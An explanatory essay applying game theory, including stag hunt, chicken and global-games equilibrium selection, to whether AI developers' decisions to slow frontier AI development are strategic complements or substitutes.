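# Is slowing frontier AI development a game of strategic complements?

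## Strategic complements and the games a slowdown could be

In 2026, some developers of frontier AI, the most capable AI systems, said they would slow down if their rivals did. Anthropic expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same, according to Heise's *Skynet scenario*.

Whether such offers can lead to a slowdown depends on what economists call strategic complementarity. Slowing is a strategic complement if a developer gains more from slowing, or loses less, when its rivals slow too. It is a strategic substitute if rivals' slowing makes the developer more eager to race, for instance because it could capture more of the market.

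The public debate has mostly used the names of famous games instead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called the problem "the classic prisoner's dilemma". An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, argues that the race becomes a stag hunt once the danger is high enough. Chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way, is a third candidate. These names give some information about complementarity, but less than one might expect.

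### Two gains and the difference between them

In this model, two developers each choose whether to slow or race. Slowing means developing frontier AI more slowly than one could, so both a pause and a deliberately paced schedule count. Racing means developing it as fast as one can. Each developer has four possible payoffs. A payoff is a number that represents everything the developer cares about, such as profit, influence and staying alive. Game theorists traditionally label the four payoffs R (reward), S (sucker's payoff), T (temptation) and P (punishment).

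| Developer's own payoff | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows | R | S |
| Developer races | T | P |

The gain from slowing together, G1, is R − T. It compares slowing with racing when the rival slows. The gain from slowing alone, G0, is S − P, the same comparison when the rival races. Either "gain" can be negative, and most people who speak of an AI race think that at least one of them is. Complementarity, K, is the difference between the two:

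K = G1 − G0 = (R − T) − (S − P)

Slowing is a complement when K is positive and a substitute when K is negative.

Suppose a developer cannot see what its rival will do and believes the rival will slow with probability q. Its expected gain from slowing is q × G1 + (1 − q) × G0, which simplifies to G0 + q × K. So K is also the rate at which the expected gain from slowing rises as the developer becomes more confident that its rival will slow. If K is negative, greater confidence reduces that gain, which is a problem for any plan that consists mainly of verification and trust-building.

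The terms "strategic complements" and "strategic substitutes" come from the study of markets with few firms. Neary (2026), in *When are complements and substitutes dual?*, traces them to a 1985 article by Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer, who called actions complements when one player doing more strengthens the others' incentive to do more, and substitutes when it weakens that incentive. Prices are the usual example of complements, because a firm can profitably charge more when a competitor does. Quantities are the usual example of substitutes, because when a competitor produces more, the market has less room for other firms' output.

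The formal condition for strategic complements is "increasing differences", which means that the payoff difference between a higher and a lower action grows or stays the same when another player moves to the higher action. For two actions, a (lower) and b (higher), Neary writes the effect of the other player's switch as [u(b,b) − u(a,b)] − [u(b,a) − u(a,a)], with the player's own action first in each pair. If b is slowing and a is racing, this expression is K. With several rivals, the condition must hold for each rival's switch separately, whatever the remaining rivals are doing. A laboratory with four competitors could therefore meet the condition when the first one slows but fail it when the last one does.

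Calling slowing the "higher" action is a convention, but it has to be the same convention for everyone. Neary shows that swapping the labels of one player's actions in a two-player game turns complements into substitutes and vice versa. An analyst could therefore label American slowing and Chinese racing as the "high" actions and turn a game of chicken into a game of complements, without changing what either country wants to do. When three developers all affect one another, no relabelling can reverse every relationship at once. The distinction then matters because a game of complements always has at least one stable outcome in which nobody randomises, whereas some games of substitutes among three such players have none.

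### The named games

In the tables below, the first number in each cell is for the developer choosing the row, and the second is for its rival.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Race | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this game, racing gives each developer a higher payoff whatever its rival does. If the rival slows, racing yields 5 and slowing yields 3, so the gain from slowing, G1, is −2. If the rival races, racing yields 1 and slowing yields 0, so the gain, G0, is −1. Mutual racing is therefore the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of actions from which neither developer would want to depart alone, even though both would prefer mutual slowing.

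| Stag hunt | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Race | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt is also called the trust dilemma or the assurance game. Each developer's best reply is to do what the other does, so there are two equilibria, one in which both slow and one in which both race, and both developers prefer the first. Here G1 is 1, G0 is −2 and K is 3, so by the formula above a developer slows if it thinks the rival is more than two-thirds likely to slow.

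| Chicken | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Race | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

In chicken, each developer wants to do the opposite of its rival. Both racing is the worst outcome for each, but each would most like to race while the other slows. Without randomising, the only equilibria are the two in which one developer races and the other slows. With G1 = −2, G0 = 1 and K = −3, a developer slows only if it thinks the probability that its rival will slow is below one-third.

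| Harmony | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5, 5 | 2, 3 |
| Race | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

In the harmony game, a developer gains from slowing whether or not its rival slows, so one that understands its own position needs no treaty to make it slow.

In Deadlock, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, and both prefer mutual racing to mutual slowing, so there is no dilemma to resolve.

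### What the name leaves open

The sign of K is fixed in two of these games. K is positive in a stag hunt, because G1 is positive and G0 is negative, and negative in chicken, where those signs are reversed. In the prisoner's dilemma, harmony and deadlock, the two gains have the same sign, so K can be positive or negative.

The prisoner's dilemma in the table above has T, R, P, S = 5, 3, 1, 0 and K = −1. Changing the payoffs to 4, 3, 1, −1 preserves their ordering, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but G1 is now −1, G0 is −2 and K is +1. In the original game, slowing reduces a developer's payoff more when the rival slows, because the gain from racing ahead to capture the market is large, whereas in the altered game it reduces the payoff more when the rival races, because being left behind is so bad.

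Both pairs of developers race, so an observer couldn't tell them apart by their behavior. A fine of 1.5 on racing would make them differ by cutting T and P by 1.5. The version with K = −1 would become a game of chicken, in which each developer would slow down only if it expected the other to race. The version with K = +1 would become a stag hunt, in which each would slow down if assured that the other would too.

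This is a problem for using much of the existing literature, which focuses on the order of payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the pro-racing view as a prisoner's dilemma matrix and warns readers not to put much weight on the numbers beyond their order. The order is enough to show that racing dominates, but finding the sign of K requires a scale on which we can compare the sizes of two differences. Multiplying all of a developer's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, doesn't change the sign of K. Stretching some of the gaps between payoffs and shrinking others may change it, even if the ranking stays the same.

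A developer can also benefit from a rival's slowdown without the game being one of strategic complements, so the benefit alone is not evidence of complementarity. Suppose a rival's slowdown makes the world safer, and that this is worth 2 to a developer whether or not it slows as well. R and T both rise by 2, so the developer is better off, but G1 and K are unchanged. The round-by-round game in an experimental study, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), has T, R, P, S = 2.4, 1, 2, 0.6, which makes it a deadlock with K = 0. Adding the safety benefit of 2 to T and R turns it into a prisoner's dilemma, because mutual slowing now beats mutual racing, but K is still zero.

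Much of what people said in 2026 about slowing down concerns G0, the gain from slowing while others race. "We can't pause," said the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), "because the Chinese won't pause." AI company employees made a similar point in an open letter in July 2026, complaining that any laboratory that slowed alone would lose too much. Both statements imply that G0 is negative, which rules out chicken and harmony but fits the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and deadlock. Axios called the situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma", explaining that everyone may be safer slowing together while anyone who slows alone risks defeat. That description fits a stag hunt just as well. A prisoner's dilemma also requires that a laboratory would go on racing even after all the others had slowed.

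Other writers do take a position on G1. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but each side sabotages the other anyway. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, hold that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state, which makes G1 positive and leaves G0 open. Anthropic's conditional offer also suggests that G1 is positive. A company that makes such an offer while continuing to develop at speed is describing a stag hunt, and K is positive if one takes the company at its word. But the company gives up nothing until the others slow, so the offer is weak evidence about what it would do if they did. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse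 race*, questions the incentive to race, arguing that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly", which is close to the harmony game.

The same distinction matters in a dispute within the LessWrong essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*. The essay quotes Hunter Ash, a critic of AI treaties, who argues that if the other side builds advanced AI in secret and gets it roughly right, "They win and you lose." The essay replies that the badness of losing cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. That is correct, because losing to a rival who raced affects S and P but not R − T. Ash's worry still matters, though, because a worse loss can make cooperation very fragile even as it raises complementarity. If S in the stag hunt table falls from 0 to −7, the game is still a stag hunt, but G0 falls to −9, K rises to 10, and a developer has to be 90% sure that its rival will slow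 before it slows too.

### Two paths as danger rises

The game can change as the danger from frontier AI changes. If each racing developer adds to the chance of a disaster that harms everyone, a developer that slows removes its own contribution, whatever its rival does. More danger therefore raises both G1 and G0. Both are negative in a prisoner's dilemma, but as the danger grows they rise and eventually become positive. The game in between depends on which becomes positive first.

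Suppose that every developer that races imposes an expected harm on both developers, itself included. With one racer the harm comes off T and S once; with two racers it comes off P twice; R stays as it was. Starting from the two prisoner's dilemmas above and raising the harm from 0 to 1.5 and then to 3 gives:

| K | Harm per racer | T | R | P | S | G1 | G0 | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
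| +1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| +1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 | −2 | −2.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Stag hunt |
| +1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | −5 | −4 | 2 | 1 | Harmony |
| −1 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| −1 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3 | −2 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Chicken |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −5 | −3 | 1 | 2 | Harmony |

As the harm per racer rises with K positive, the gain from slowing together turns positive before the gain from slowing alone, and the game changes from prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt to harmony. With K negative, the gain from slowing alone turns positive first, and the game passes through chicken instead of stag hunt. The sign of K therefore matters for behaviour only in the middle range, which here is a harm per racer between 1 and 2. This range widens as K moves further from zero. If K is zero, there is no middle range, and the game changes directly from prisoner's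 dilemma to harmony.

Someone who thinks the danger is very small or overwhelming can therefore ignore complementarity. Most people arguing about a slowdown seem to be in between, and for them the value of a promise to slow depends on complementarity, because proof that a rival has slowed is a reason to slow in a stag hunt but a reason to race in chicken. The theorems that select a single outcome when players have noisy private information also rely on K being positive.

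The table keeps K constant for simplicity. In a real race, danger may change K as well, and it may not raise the two gains at the same rate. If one reckless developer can cause the whole disaster, slowing while the rival races adds little safety, and G0 hardly rises. The LessWrong essay assumes something close to this, that only the first system to arrive matters and a loser's system cannot do the damage. In its model, the game then remains a stag hunt until doom is certain. If a losing developer's AI can cause the disaster too, the game becomes harmony in the upper part of the danger range.

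*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds the same two crossings in a model of two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. As the harm from losing control rises, a state reaches one threshold at which it would pause if its rival paused, where G1 is zero, and another at which it would pause even if its rival raced, where G0 is zero. The paper calculates these thresholds separately for the state that is ahead and the one behind, and they can differ. In the case it calls subversion, the leader fears losing control enough to pause, while the laggard sees a small chance to overtake and races. No single name from the tables above covers this case, because each side has its own G1, G0 and K. A leader's willingness to slow is therefore weak evidence of the laggard's.

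## Why global-games results need slowing to be a complement

A stag hunt has two stable outcomes, here joint slowing and joint racing, and its payoffs don't settle which will occur. The theory of global games often singles out one of them, but its main theorems apply only if slowing is a strategic complement.

In a global game, each player sees the true state of the world with a small private error. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) developed the theory for two players with two actions each. Chance draws the payoffs from a class of games, so a player with a noisy view of its own game must also consider similar games, in some of which one action is plainly best. As the noise shrinks towards zero, repeatedly deleting the choices that no rational player would make leaves a single outcome. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*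 (Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, 2003) extended this result to any number of players and actions, but with more than two players or more than two actions, the surviving outcome can depend on fine details of the noise.

In an AI race, the state would be the danger from frontier AI. Each lab runs its own tests and forms an estimate of that danger that is close to the truth but slightly different from its rival's.

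### What the theorems assume

Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, a survey of the field, set out conditions under which a game with two actions has a single outcome. Applied to slowing, the important ones are:

- Slowing is a strategic complement, or at least never a substitute.
- The gain from slowing rises with the danger, or at least never falls.
- There is a dominance region at each end. If the danger is low enough, racing is best whatever the others do, and if it is high enough, slowing is.
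- Each developer's private error is small compared with the uncertainty that all of them share.

Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give much the same list for the theorem with many players and actions. The players must also know how the errors arise, so that each can work out what the others have probably seen. If two laboratories openly disagree about the danger because one dismisses it, their payoffs differ, and the disagreement doesn't count as noise.

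### The infection argument for two developers

Suppose that a developer gains x − w from slowing if its rival slows and x − w − K if its rival races, where x is the danger and w is the market prize the developer gives up by slowing when its rival has slowed too. With w = 1 and K = 2, the two gains are x − 1 and x − 3. Racing is dominant when x is below 1, slowing is dominant when x is above 3, and the game is a stag hunt in between.

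Each developer gets a reading of the danger, x, with an error that is equally likely to be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5. It knows nothing else about x, so its best estimate is its own reading, and its rival's reading is as likely to be higher as lower.

A developer that reads less than 1 races. If a developer reads exactly 1, there is a 50% chance that its rival has read less than 1 and will race. Even if the rival slows at every reading above 1, the developer's expected gain from slowing is 1 − 1 − 2 × 0.5 = −1, so it races too. The same reasoning applies to readings up to about 1.38, where the chance that the rival has read less than 1 falls to 19% and the expected gain from slowing reaches zero.

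Both developers can work this out, so each knows that the other races at every reading below 1.38. That makes racing the better choice at readings slightly above 1.38 too, and repeating the argument extends this to higher readings. The same reasoning also works downwards from high readings. A developer whose reading is exactly 3 has at least a 50% chance of facing a rival that slows, so its expected gain from slowing is at least 1, and it also slows at readings somewhat below 3.

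| Round of deletion | Developer must race below | Developer must slow above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 2.62 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 2.40 |
| 4 | 1.74 | 2.26 |
| 5 | 1.83 | 2.17 |
| Limit | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The two boundaries meet at 2, where a developer that thinks its rival has a 50% chance of slowing is indifferent between slowing and not slowing. In general, they meet at w + K/2. Economists call this process infection or contagion, because behaviour that is at first certain only at the extremes spreads inwards until it covers the whole range.

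The size of the error affects how fast the boundaries move but not where they meet. Morris and Shin work through van Damme and Carlsson's original example with normally distributed errors. Two investors each gain θ if both invest, and an investor who invests alone gains θ − 1. However small the errors are, each invests only if their reading of θ is above one-half.

A unique outcome isn't necessarily a good one. If both developers knew for certain that the danger was 1.5, both slowing would be stable, but with private errors the infection from below rules it out and both race. The investors have the same problem, since investing together would be profitable at any θ above zero.

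Each round of the argument uses complementarity. To delete slowing at a given reading, one has to show that it does worse than racing against every strategy the rival might still use, and there are infinitely many of these. When K is positive, it's enough to check the strategy in which the rival slows as often as it still can, because no other strategy makes slowing more attractive. Under that strategy, the rival races below some cutoff reading and slows above it. Each round then only has to move a cutoff, and the cutoffs always move inwards because the gain from slowing rises with the danger.

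Complementarity also makes small incentives more powerful. *Unraveling Coordination Problems* (Heijmans 2023) studies a planner who wants everyone in such a game to take the same action and can pay them to do so. Paying one player makes the action more attractive to the others, which in turn makes it more attractive to the first player, so the planner doesn't have to pay anyone enough to make the action dominant. In the example above, a reward of 0.5 to each developer for slowing would lower the meeting point from 2 to 1.5, while making slowing dominant at a danger of 1.5 would take a reward of 1.5.

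### What breaks when slowing is a substitute

Now let K be −2, and raise w to 3 to keep the boundaries the same. The gain from slowing is x − 3 if the rival slows and x − 1 if it races. Racing is still dominant when x is below 1, and slowing is still dominant when x is above 3, but between 1 and 3 the game is chicken.

The first round of deletion works as before. A developer whose reading is just above 1 again knows that its rival may well have read less than 1 and be racing. In the stag hunt this was a reason to race too, but in chicken it is a reason to slow. Slowing can be deleted at this reading only if it is worse than racing even against the rival that makes slowing most attractive, which is one that races at every reading up to 3. Against that rival, slowing is better than racing at any reading above 1. Deletion therefore stops after one round and leaves the choice undecided at every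 reading between 1 and 3.

The developers can't settle on a cutoff rule at 2 either, even though a developer that reads exactly 2 and thinks its rival has a 50% chance of slowing is again indifferent. If the rival follows this rule and a developer reads 2.2, there is a 68% chance that the rival has read more than 2 and will slow. The developer's expected gain from slowing is 2.2 − 3 + 2 × 0.32, or −0.16, so it races. If it reads 1.8, the rival will probably race, and the developer gains 0.16 by slowing. Its best reply to the cutoff rule is therefore to race below 1, slow between 1 and 2, race between 2 and 3, and slow above 3, which is the opposite of the rival's rule between 1 and 3.

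The cutoff rule can still hold if the errors in developers' readings are large enough. As a developer's reading rises past the cutoff, the higher estimated danger raises its gain from slowing one for one, while the rival's greater likelihood of slowing reduces that gain. If errors are uniform with half-width e, the probability that the rival slows rises at a rate of 1/(2e) at the cutoff and more slowly elsewhere. The gain therefore changes at a rate of 1 − |K|/(2e) at the cutoff, so the rule holds only if 2e is at least |K|.

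Karp, Lee and Mason (2003), in *A Global Game with Strategic Substitutes and Complements*, derived a general condition for a large population that reduces to the same inequality when the interaction is linear. In the example, e would have to be at least 1. Readings of the same true danger would then span at least 2 units, the width of the whole range in which the game is chicken, so two developers would barely know which game they were in.

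When the errors are smaller than that, the example still has two stable outcomes. In one, the first developer slows at every reading above 1 and the second slows only above 3. In the other, they swap roles. Each developer is doing the best it can in both outcomes, and the private information favours neither outcome. So the noise that led to a single outcome in the stag hunt does not determine who gives way in chicken.

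### More noise helps substitutes and hurts complements

Morris and Shin (2005), in *Notes on Strategic Substitutes and Complements in Global Games*, worked out how the size of normally distributed errors affects games of complements (K > 0) and substitutes (K < 0). If the players have no shared view of the state beforehand, a game of complements has a single outcome whatever the size of the errors. In a game of substitutes, a cutoff rule is an equilibrium only if the standard deviation of the errors is at least |K|/3.54, and ruling out all other outcomes requires at least |K|/1.77. With K = −2, those minimums are about 0.56 and 1.13.

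A shared starting estimate changes both results. Morris and Shin, following the economist Roger Guesnerie, note that more uncertainty about the state makes it easier to reach a single outcome by repeatedly deleting dominated strategies when actions are complements, and harder when they are substitutes. With complements, an informative shared estimate can prevent this, because players may rely on it more than on their own readings and can then coordinate on either outcome.

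This is why the theorems require small private errors, though the errors can still be fairly large. In the standard investment example in *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (Ui, 2024), the paper's formula implies that if players share an initial estimate with a variance of 0.5, the outcome is sure to be unique as long as the variance of their private errors is below about 1.9. Above that, there can be multiple outcomes again. Ui also finds that players who don't know how good their information is, and who assume the worst, lean towards whichever action has a constant payoff. That result is hard to apply to AI because the payoffs from racing and slowing both depend on the danger and on the rival.

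The developers also have to keep their readings to themselves, or at least not believe each other's. Otherwise they might share test results and agree to slow whenever that was best for both. Morris and Shin describe an analysis by Sandeep Baliga and Stephen Morris of when such talk works. If a player gains from the other's investing only when it also invests, both can report their readings honestly and reach the best outcome. If each player gains from the other's investing whether or not it invests, each wants to persuade the other to invest, and fully honest reports are no longer stable.

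Slowing seems to be a case of the second kind. A rival's slowdown makes the world safer and leaves more of the market to others, so a developer has a reason to exaggerate the danger whether or not it plans to slow. Rivals would then give little weight to its unverified warnings, and each developer's reading of the danger would in effect stay private.

### Slowdowns that are complements only up to a point

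With several AI laboratories, slowing may be a complement while few have slowed and a substitute once most have. When the first few rivals slow, a developer loses less by joining them, because it no longer falls behind everyone. Its gain from slowing would therefore rise at first. That gain would fall once nearly all its rivals had slowed, because the last developer still racing could have the market to itself.

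Bank runs are only partly games of strategic complements, but Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner found that they can still have a unique outcome. A depositor has more reason to withdraw as others do, until the bank runs out of money. After that, each extra withdrawal leaves less for others in the queue. Morris and Shin report that the bank-run model replaces full complementarity with a weaker condition called single crossing. As more players take an action, the gain from it may rise and fall, but it can change sign only once, from negative to positive. Goldstein and Pauzner showed that, with uniform errors, the model has one equilibrium, in which everyone uses the same cutoff. Morris and Shin prove that there is only one such cutoff equilibrium for a wider class of well-behaved errors, but they do not know whether other, more erratic equilibria also exist.

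For a slowdown, single crossing means that once enough laboratories have slowed to make slowing worthwhile, it remains worthwhile even if all the others join. The incentive to break away may grow as the last laboratories join, provided slowing is still the better choice. Chicken fails this condition because a laboratory does better by not slowing when all the others slow.

Karp and colleagues show how much crowding is compatible with a cutoff rule. Their example is a bar that people enjoy when it is neither empty nor packed. In one version, the benefit from going is the quality of the bar plus α − bα², where α is the share of people who go and b measures crowding. A cutoff rule works at every level of noise only if b is at most 0.75. At that limit, the benefit from company, α − bα², peaks when two-thirds of people go and is a quarter lower when everyone goes.

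The limit on b is 0.75 because, at that value, a person whose reading is exactly at the cutoff would be just willing to go if told that everybody else was going. With any more crowding, that person would stay at home. The equivalent condition for AI is that a laboratory at the cutoff must still be willing to slow after learning that all its competitors have slowed.

If crowding is stronger than this and the errors are small, any equilibrium is non-monotonic. A somewhat worse reading of the danger can lead a developer to race, because the developer infers that everyone else is about to slow. Karp and colleagues expect that in any such equilibrium where developers don't randomise, the ranges of readings that lead to slowing and to racing alternate rapidly. Developers' reactions to bad news would look arbitrary to an outside observer.

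The version Karp and colleagues published in 2007 included a proof that an equilibrium always exists. In *A Global Game with Strategic Substitutes and Complements: Comment*, Hoffmann and Sabarwal (2014) showed that this proof relies on compactness, a mathematical property that the set of strategies doesn't have. A later version, *A Global Game with Strategic Substitutes and Complements: Note*, gives a different proof for a finite number of players. The error doesn't affect the condition for a cutoff rule, which one can check directly. But for the large population, the claim about erratic behaviour now applies only to any equilibria that exist, and Karp and colleagues leave open how many there are.

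### Unequal rivals in a game of chicken

Global games can select a unique outcome even when actions are pure substitutes, if the players differ. In *A Dominance Solvable Global Game with Strategic Substitutes*, Harrison and Jara-Moroni noted that economists had not yet proved this by repeatedly deleting dominated strategies, then studied a game with three players. Their later paper, *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* (2021), covers any number of players with two actions each. If the players' payoffs are asymmetric, a single equilibrium remains as the noise vanishes. In that equilibrium, the players switch actions at different cutoffs, and the asymmetry determines their order.

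A small change to the chicken example shows this. Suppose the first developer still has w = 3, but the second has w = 3.4 because it values the market more. Racing is now dominant for the second developer up to a danger of 1.4, while the first will slow above 1 if its rival races. Between 1 and 1.4, the only possible outcome is therefore that the first slows and the second races. The infection can spread upwards from this small range.

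Hoffmann and Sabarwal (2018), in *Monotone Global Games*, proved how far an outcome spreads from its dominance region. Each player must be sure enough that the other will play its part in the outcome before it is willing to play its own. If the two minimum probabilities add up to less than 1 throughout a range of states that touches a dominance region for that outcome, then it is the only outcome that survives anywhere in the range when the noise is small enough. At a danger of 2, the first developer slows if it is at least 50% sure that the second will race, and the second races if it is at least 30% sure that the first will slow. These minimums add up to 0.8 at every danger from 1.4 to 3, and to less than 1 everywhere between 1 and 3.4.

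So for any danger between 1 and 3.4, the first developer slows and the second races. Any difference in w would have the same effect if the noise were small enough, because the two probabilities sum to 1 minus half the difference. The outcome is unique, but it isn't a joint slowdown. Both developers slow only when the danger exceeds 3.4, and by then the second would slow even if the first already had.

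If two equal rivals are playing chicken, subsidizing one of them to slow down makes it the one that slows, and the other can race with confidence. In a game of complements, the same subsidy would encourage both to slow down.

Hoffmann and Sabarwal give an example in which two countries each choose to be aggressive or to capitulate. Only the first country's taste for aggression is uncertain. The second capitulates if it observes a taste for aggression even slightly stronger than its own.

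The theorem also covers games in which actions are strategic complements for some players and substitutes for others, which could describe a race between a leader and a laggard. It doesn't require the gain from slowing to rise with the danger, and it needs only one dominance region.

This condition becomes very hard to meet as the number of players grows. With five laboratories, each would have to be willing to slow even if it thought there was less than a 20% chance that all four others would slow too.

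The standard theorems need complementarity under a labelling in which more danger pushes every developer the same way. Two-player chicken does not meet this requirement, even though relabelling one player's actions turns it into a game of complements. If slowing is the "high" action for the first developer and racing for the second, greater danger pushes the first towards its high action and the second towards its low one. This breaks the condition that the gain from the high action rises with the state. Also, at the extremes of danger, both developers race or both slow, and neither outcome is one of chicken's two pure-strategy equilibria, so the infection argument has no starting point between equal rivals.

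Hoffmann and Sabarwal took their payoffs from Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, whose 2012 model of conflict has a unique outcome under either sign of K for a different reason. Each side knows its own taste for aggression, and the two tastes are independent. A country therefore can't infer anything about its rival's taste from its own, so there is no infection.

In the slowing game, each developer has a private value w and slows if w is below x − K × p, where p is the chance that the rival races. If the rival becomes slightly more willing to slow, p falls by an amount that depends on how likely the rival's w is to be near its threshold. If that is unlikely enough, the developer's own threshold moves by less than the rival's did. Each reaction is then smaller than the one before, whether K is positive or negative, and only one pair of thresholds can be stable.

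If w is equally likely to lie anywhere in some range, this kind of uniqueness requires the range to be wider than |K|. It therefore depends on developers being seriously uncertain about each other's motives, and better intelligence about a rival could eliminate it. The United States and China may well be more uncertain about each other's motives than two laboratories whose staff and investors move between them.

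### Are both dominance regions plausible for AI?

At the lower end of the range of danger, the infection argument requires a level at which a developer would race whatever its rivals did. This seems easy to accept. If frontier AI were no more dangerous than ordinary software, few companies would hold back a better product because a competitor held back its own.

Competition can weaken even this region. *Competing to Coordinate* examines coordination games in which players also reduce each other's profits. In a speculative attack on a currency, for example, selling after a sufficiently bad signal may no longer be dominant, because too many other sellers share the gains. Similarly, a laboratory that expected all its rivals to race might doubt that another frontier model would earn back its cost. It might then hold back for commercial reasons, whatever the level of danger.

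The upper region is harder to defend because it requires a level of danger at which a developer would slow even while its rivals kept racing. Bessent's remark that America can't pause because China won't implies that the current danger is nowhere near that level. In the model from the LessWrong essay, where only the first system to arrive matters, no danger short of certain doom is high enough.

Whether there is an upper dominance region depends on how much safety a developer can produce by slowing alone. Suppose each racing developer independently has a 50% chance of causing a disaster that harms everyone. If one of two developers slows, the total risk falls from 75% to 50%. If the chance per developer is 90%, the total risk falls only from 99% to 90%. A developer may then have less reason to slow alone in the more dangerous world, because its rival will probably cause a disaster anyway.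 In that case, the gain from slowing alone stops rising with the danger, and there may be no upper dominance region.

Without an upper region, the infection runs in only one direction. Suppose the gain from slowing is x − 1 when the rival slows, as in the stag hunt above, but −2 at every level of danger when the rival races. Racing still spreads upwards from low danger and is the only choice that survives up to a danger of about 3. Above that, the two rivals might both race or both slow, however small the noise is. The theory could then show that a race was certain under some conditions, but never that a slowdown was.

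The weaker condition in Hoffmann and Sabarwal partly solves this problem, because it requires a dominance region for all players except one. With two developers, it would be enough if one were known to slow alone at some extreme level of danger and the other would slow in response. With five developers, four would have to be known to slow alone at such a level, including most of those that now say they can't stop first.

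## How shared danger and a market prize combine

Racing can win a developer a larger market share, but it can also raise the risk of a catastrophe that harms everyone. Splitting each payoff into a market part and a danger part shows whether each part makes slowing a complement or a substitute.

### Where the sign of K comes from

Let D(k) be the probability of a catastrophe when k of the two developers race, and d the loss it would bring to each of them. For simplicity, D(0) is zero, so there is no danger if both slow. Suppose also that the rivals are equal and the market is a fixed sum. They split it evenly if they do the same thing, and a developer that races alone takes an amount w from the other. Leaving out the even split, which is the same in every cell, the payoffs are:

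| Developer's own payoff | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows | 0 | −w − D(1)d |
| Developer races | w − D(1)d | −D(2)d |

This gives:

- G1 = D(1)d − w
- G0 = [D(2) − D(1)]d − w
- K = [2D(1) − D(2)]d

The market prize lowers both gains from slowing by the same amount, w, so it cancels out of K. Racing takes w from a rival that slows and avoids losing w to a rival that races. A bigger prize gives both developers more reason to race, but it doesn't make their decisions to slow more or less complementary.

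That leaves the danger. If its rival slows, a developer that also slows removes the danger that the first racer adds, D(1). If its rival races, a developer that slows removes the danger that the second racer adds, D(2) − D(1). Slowing is a strategic complement if the first racer adds more danger than the second, and a strategic substitute if the second adds more. A worse catastrophe increases the magnitude of K but doesn't change its sign.

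### Three kinds of danger

The probabilities in this table are illustrative, not estimates, and w is 1 throughout.

| Kind of danger | D(1) | D(2) | G1 | G0 | Game as d rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the winner's system matters | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10d − 1 | −1 | Prisoner's dilemma up to 10, then stag hunt |
| Independent risks | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.10d − 1 | 0.09d − 1 | Prisoner's dilemma up to 10, stag hunt up to about 11.1, then harmony |
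| Neck-and-neck haste | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05d − 1 | 0.20d − 1 | Prisoner's dilemma up to 5, chicken up to 20, then harmony |

If only the winner's system matters, a developer who slows while its rival races changes whose system might cause the catastrophe but doesn't reduce the danger. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the "cancellation effect" and concludes that even an enormous shared catastrophe won't deter a race. But Tan's comparison assumes that the rival will deploy if the developer doesn't, so it concerns only G0. The gain from slowing together rises with d, and joint slowing is stable when d is above 10.

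The table also assumes that a developer that slows never beats one that races. Suppose instead that the slower developer wins 20% of the time, and that its system is safe when it does. D(1) then falls to 0.08, and the game is a stag hunt from 12.5 to 50 and harmony above 50. Roussel and colleagues' model has a harmony region, even though only the winner's system matters, because it allows for such wins.

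With independent risks, the second racer adds 9 percentage points of risk instead of 10, because in a tenth of cases the first has already caused the catastrophe. Heal and Kunreuther (2003) studied this pattern in airline security in *You Only Die Once*. An airline can pay to screen its own bags, but a bomb may still arrive in a bag from another airline. Screening is worth less when the other airline doesn't screen, because the plane may be lost anyway. For two identical airlines, there is a range of screening costs at which it is stable for both to screen and also stable for neither to screen.

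That range is narrow when the risk is small. At a 10% risk per racer, the stag hunt covers only values of d from 10 to 11.1. At 50%, it covers values from 2 to 4.

In the haste example, a lone racer has enough of a lead to take some care, while two close rivals cut corners. Setting d to 10 gives G1 = −0.5, G0 = 1 and K = −1.5, so each developer would race if the other slowed, but would slow if the other raced.

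*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) compares two of these possibilities for companies deciding whether to let AI systems design their own successors. If two such projects are exactly twice as dangerous as one, the game is never a stag hunt. If a second project adds no danger, the game becomes a stag hunt when the risk is large enough.

Conitzer illustrates the stag hunt with two neighbours in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, but if the house is flammable, one candle will burn down the whole building. Someone who expects the neighbour to light candles might as well do the same. Conitzer suspects that people could end up in this bad equilibrium, where both light candles, out of habit, because they have always lit smaller and safer ones.

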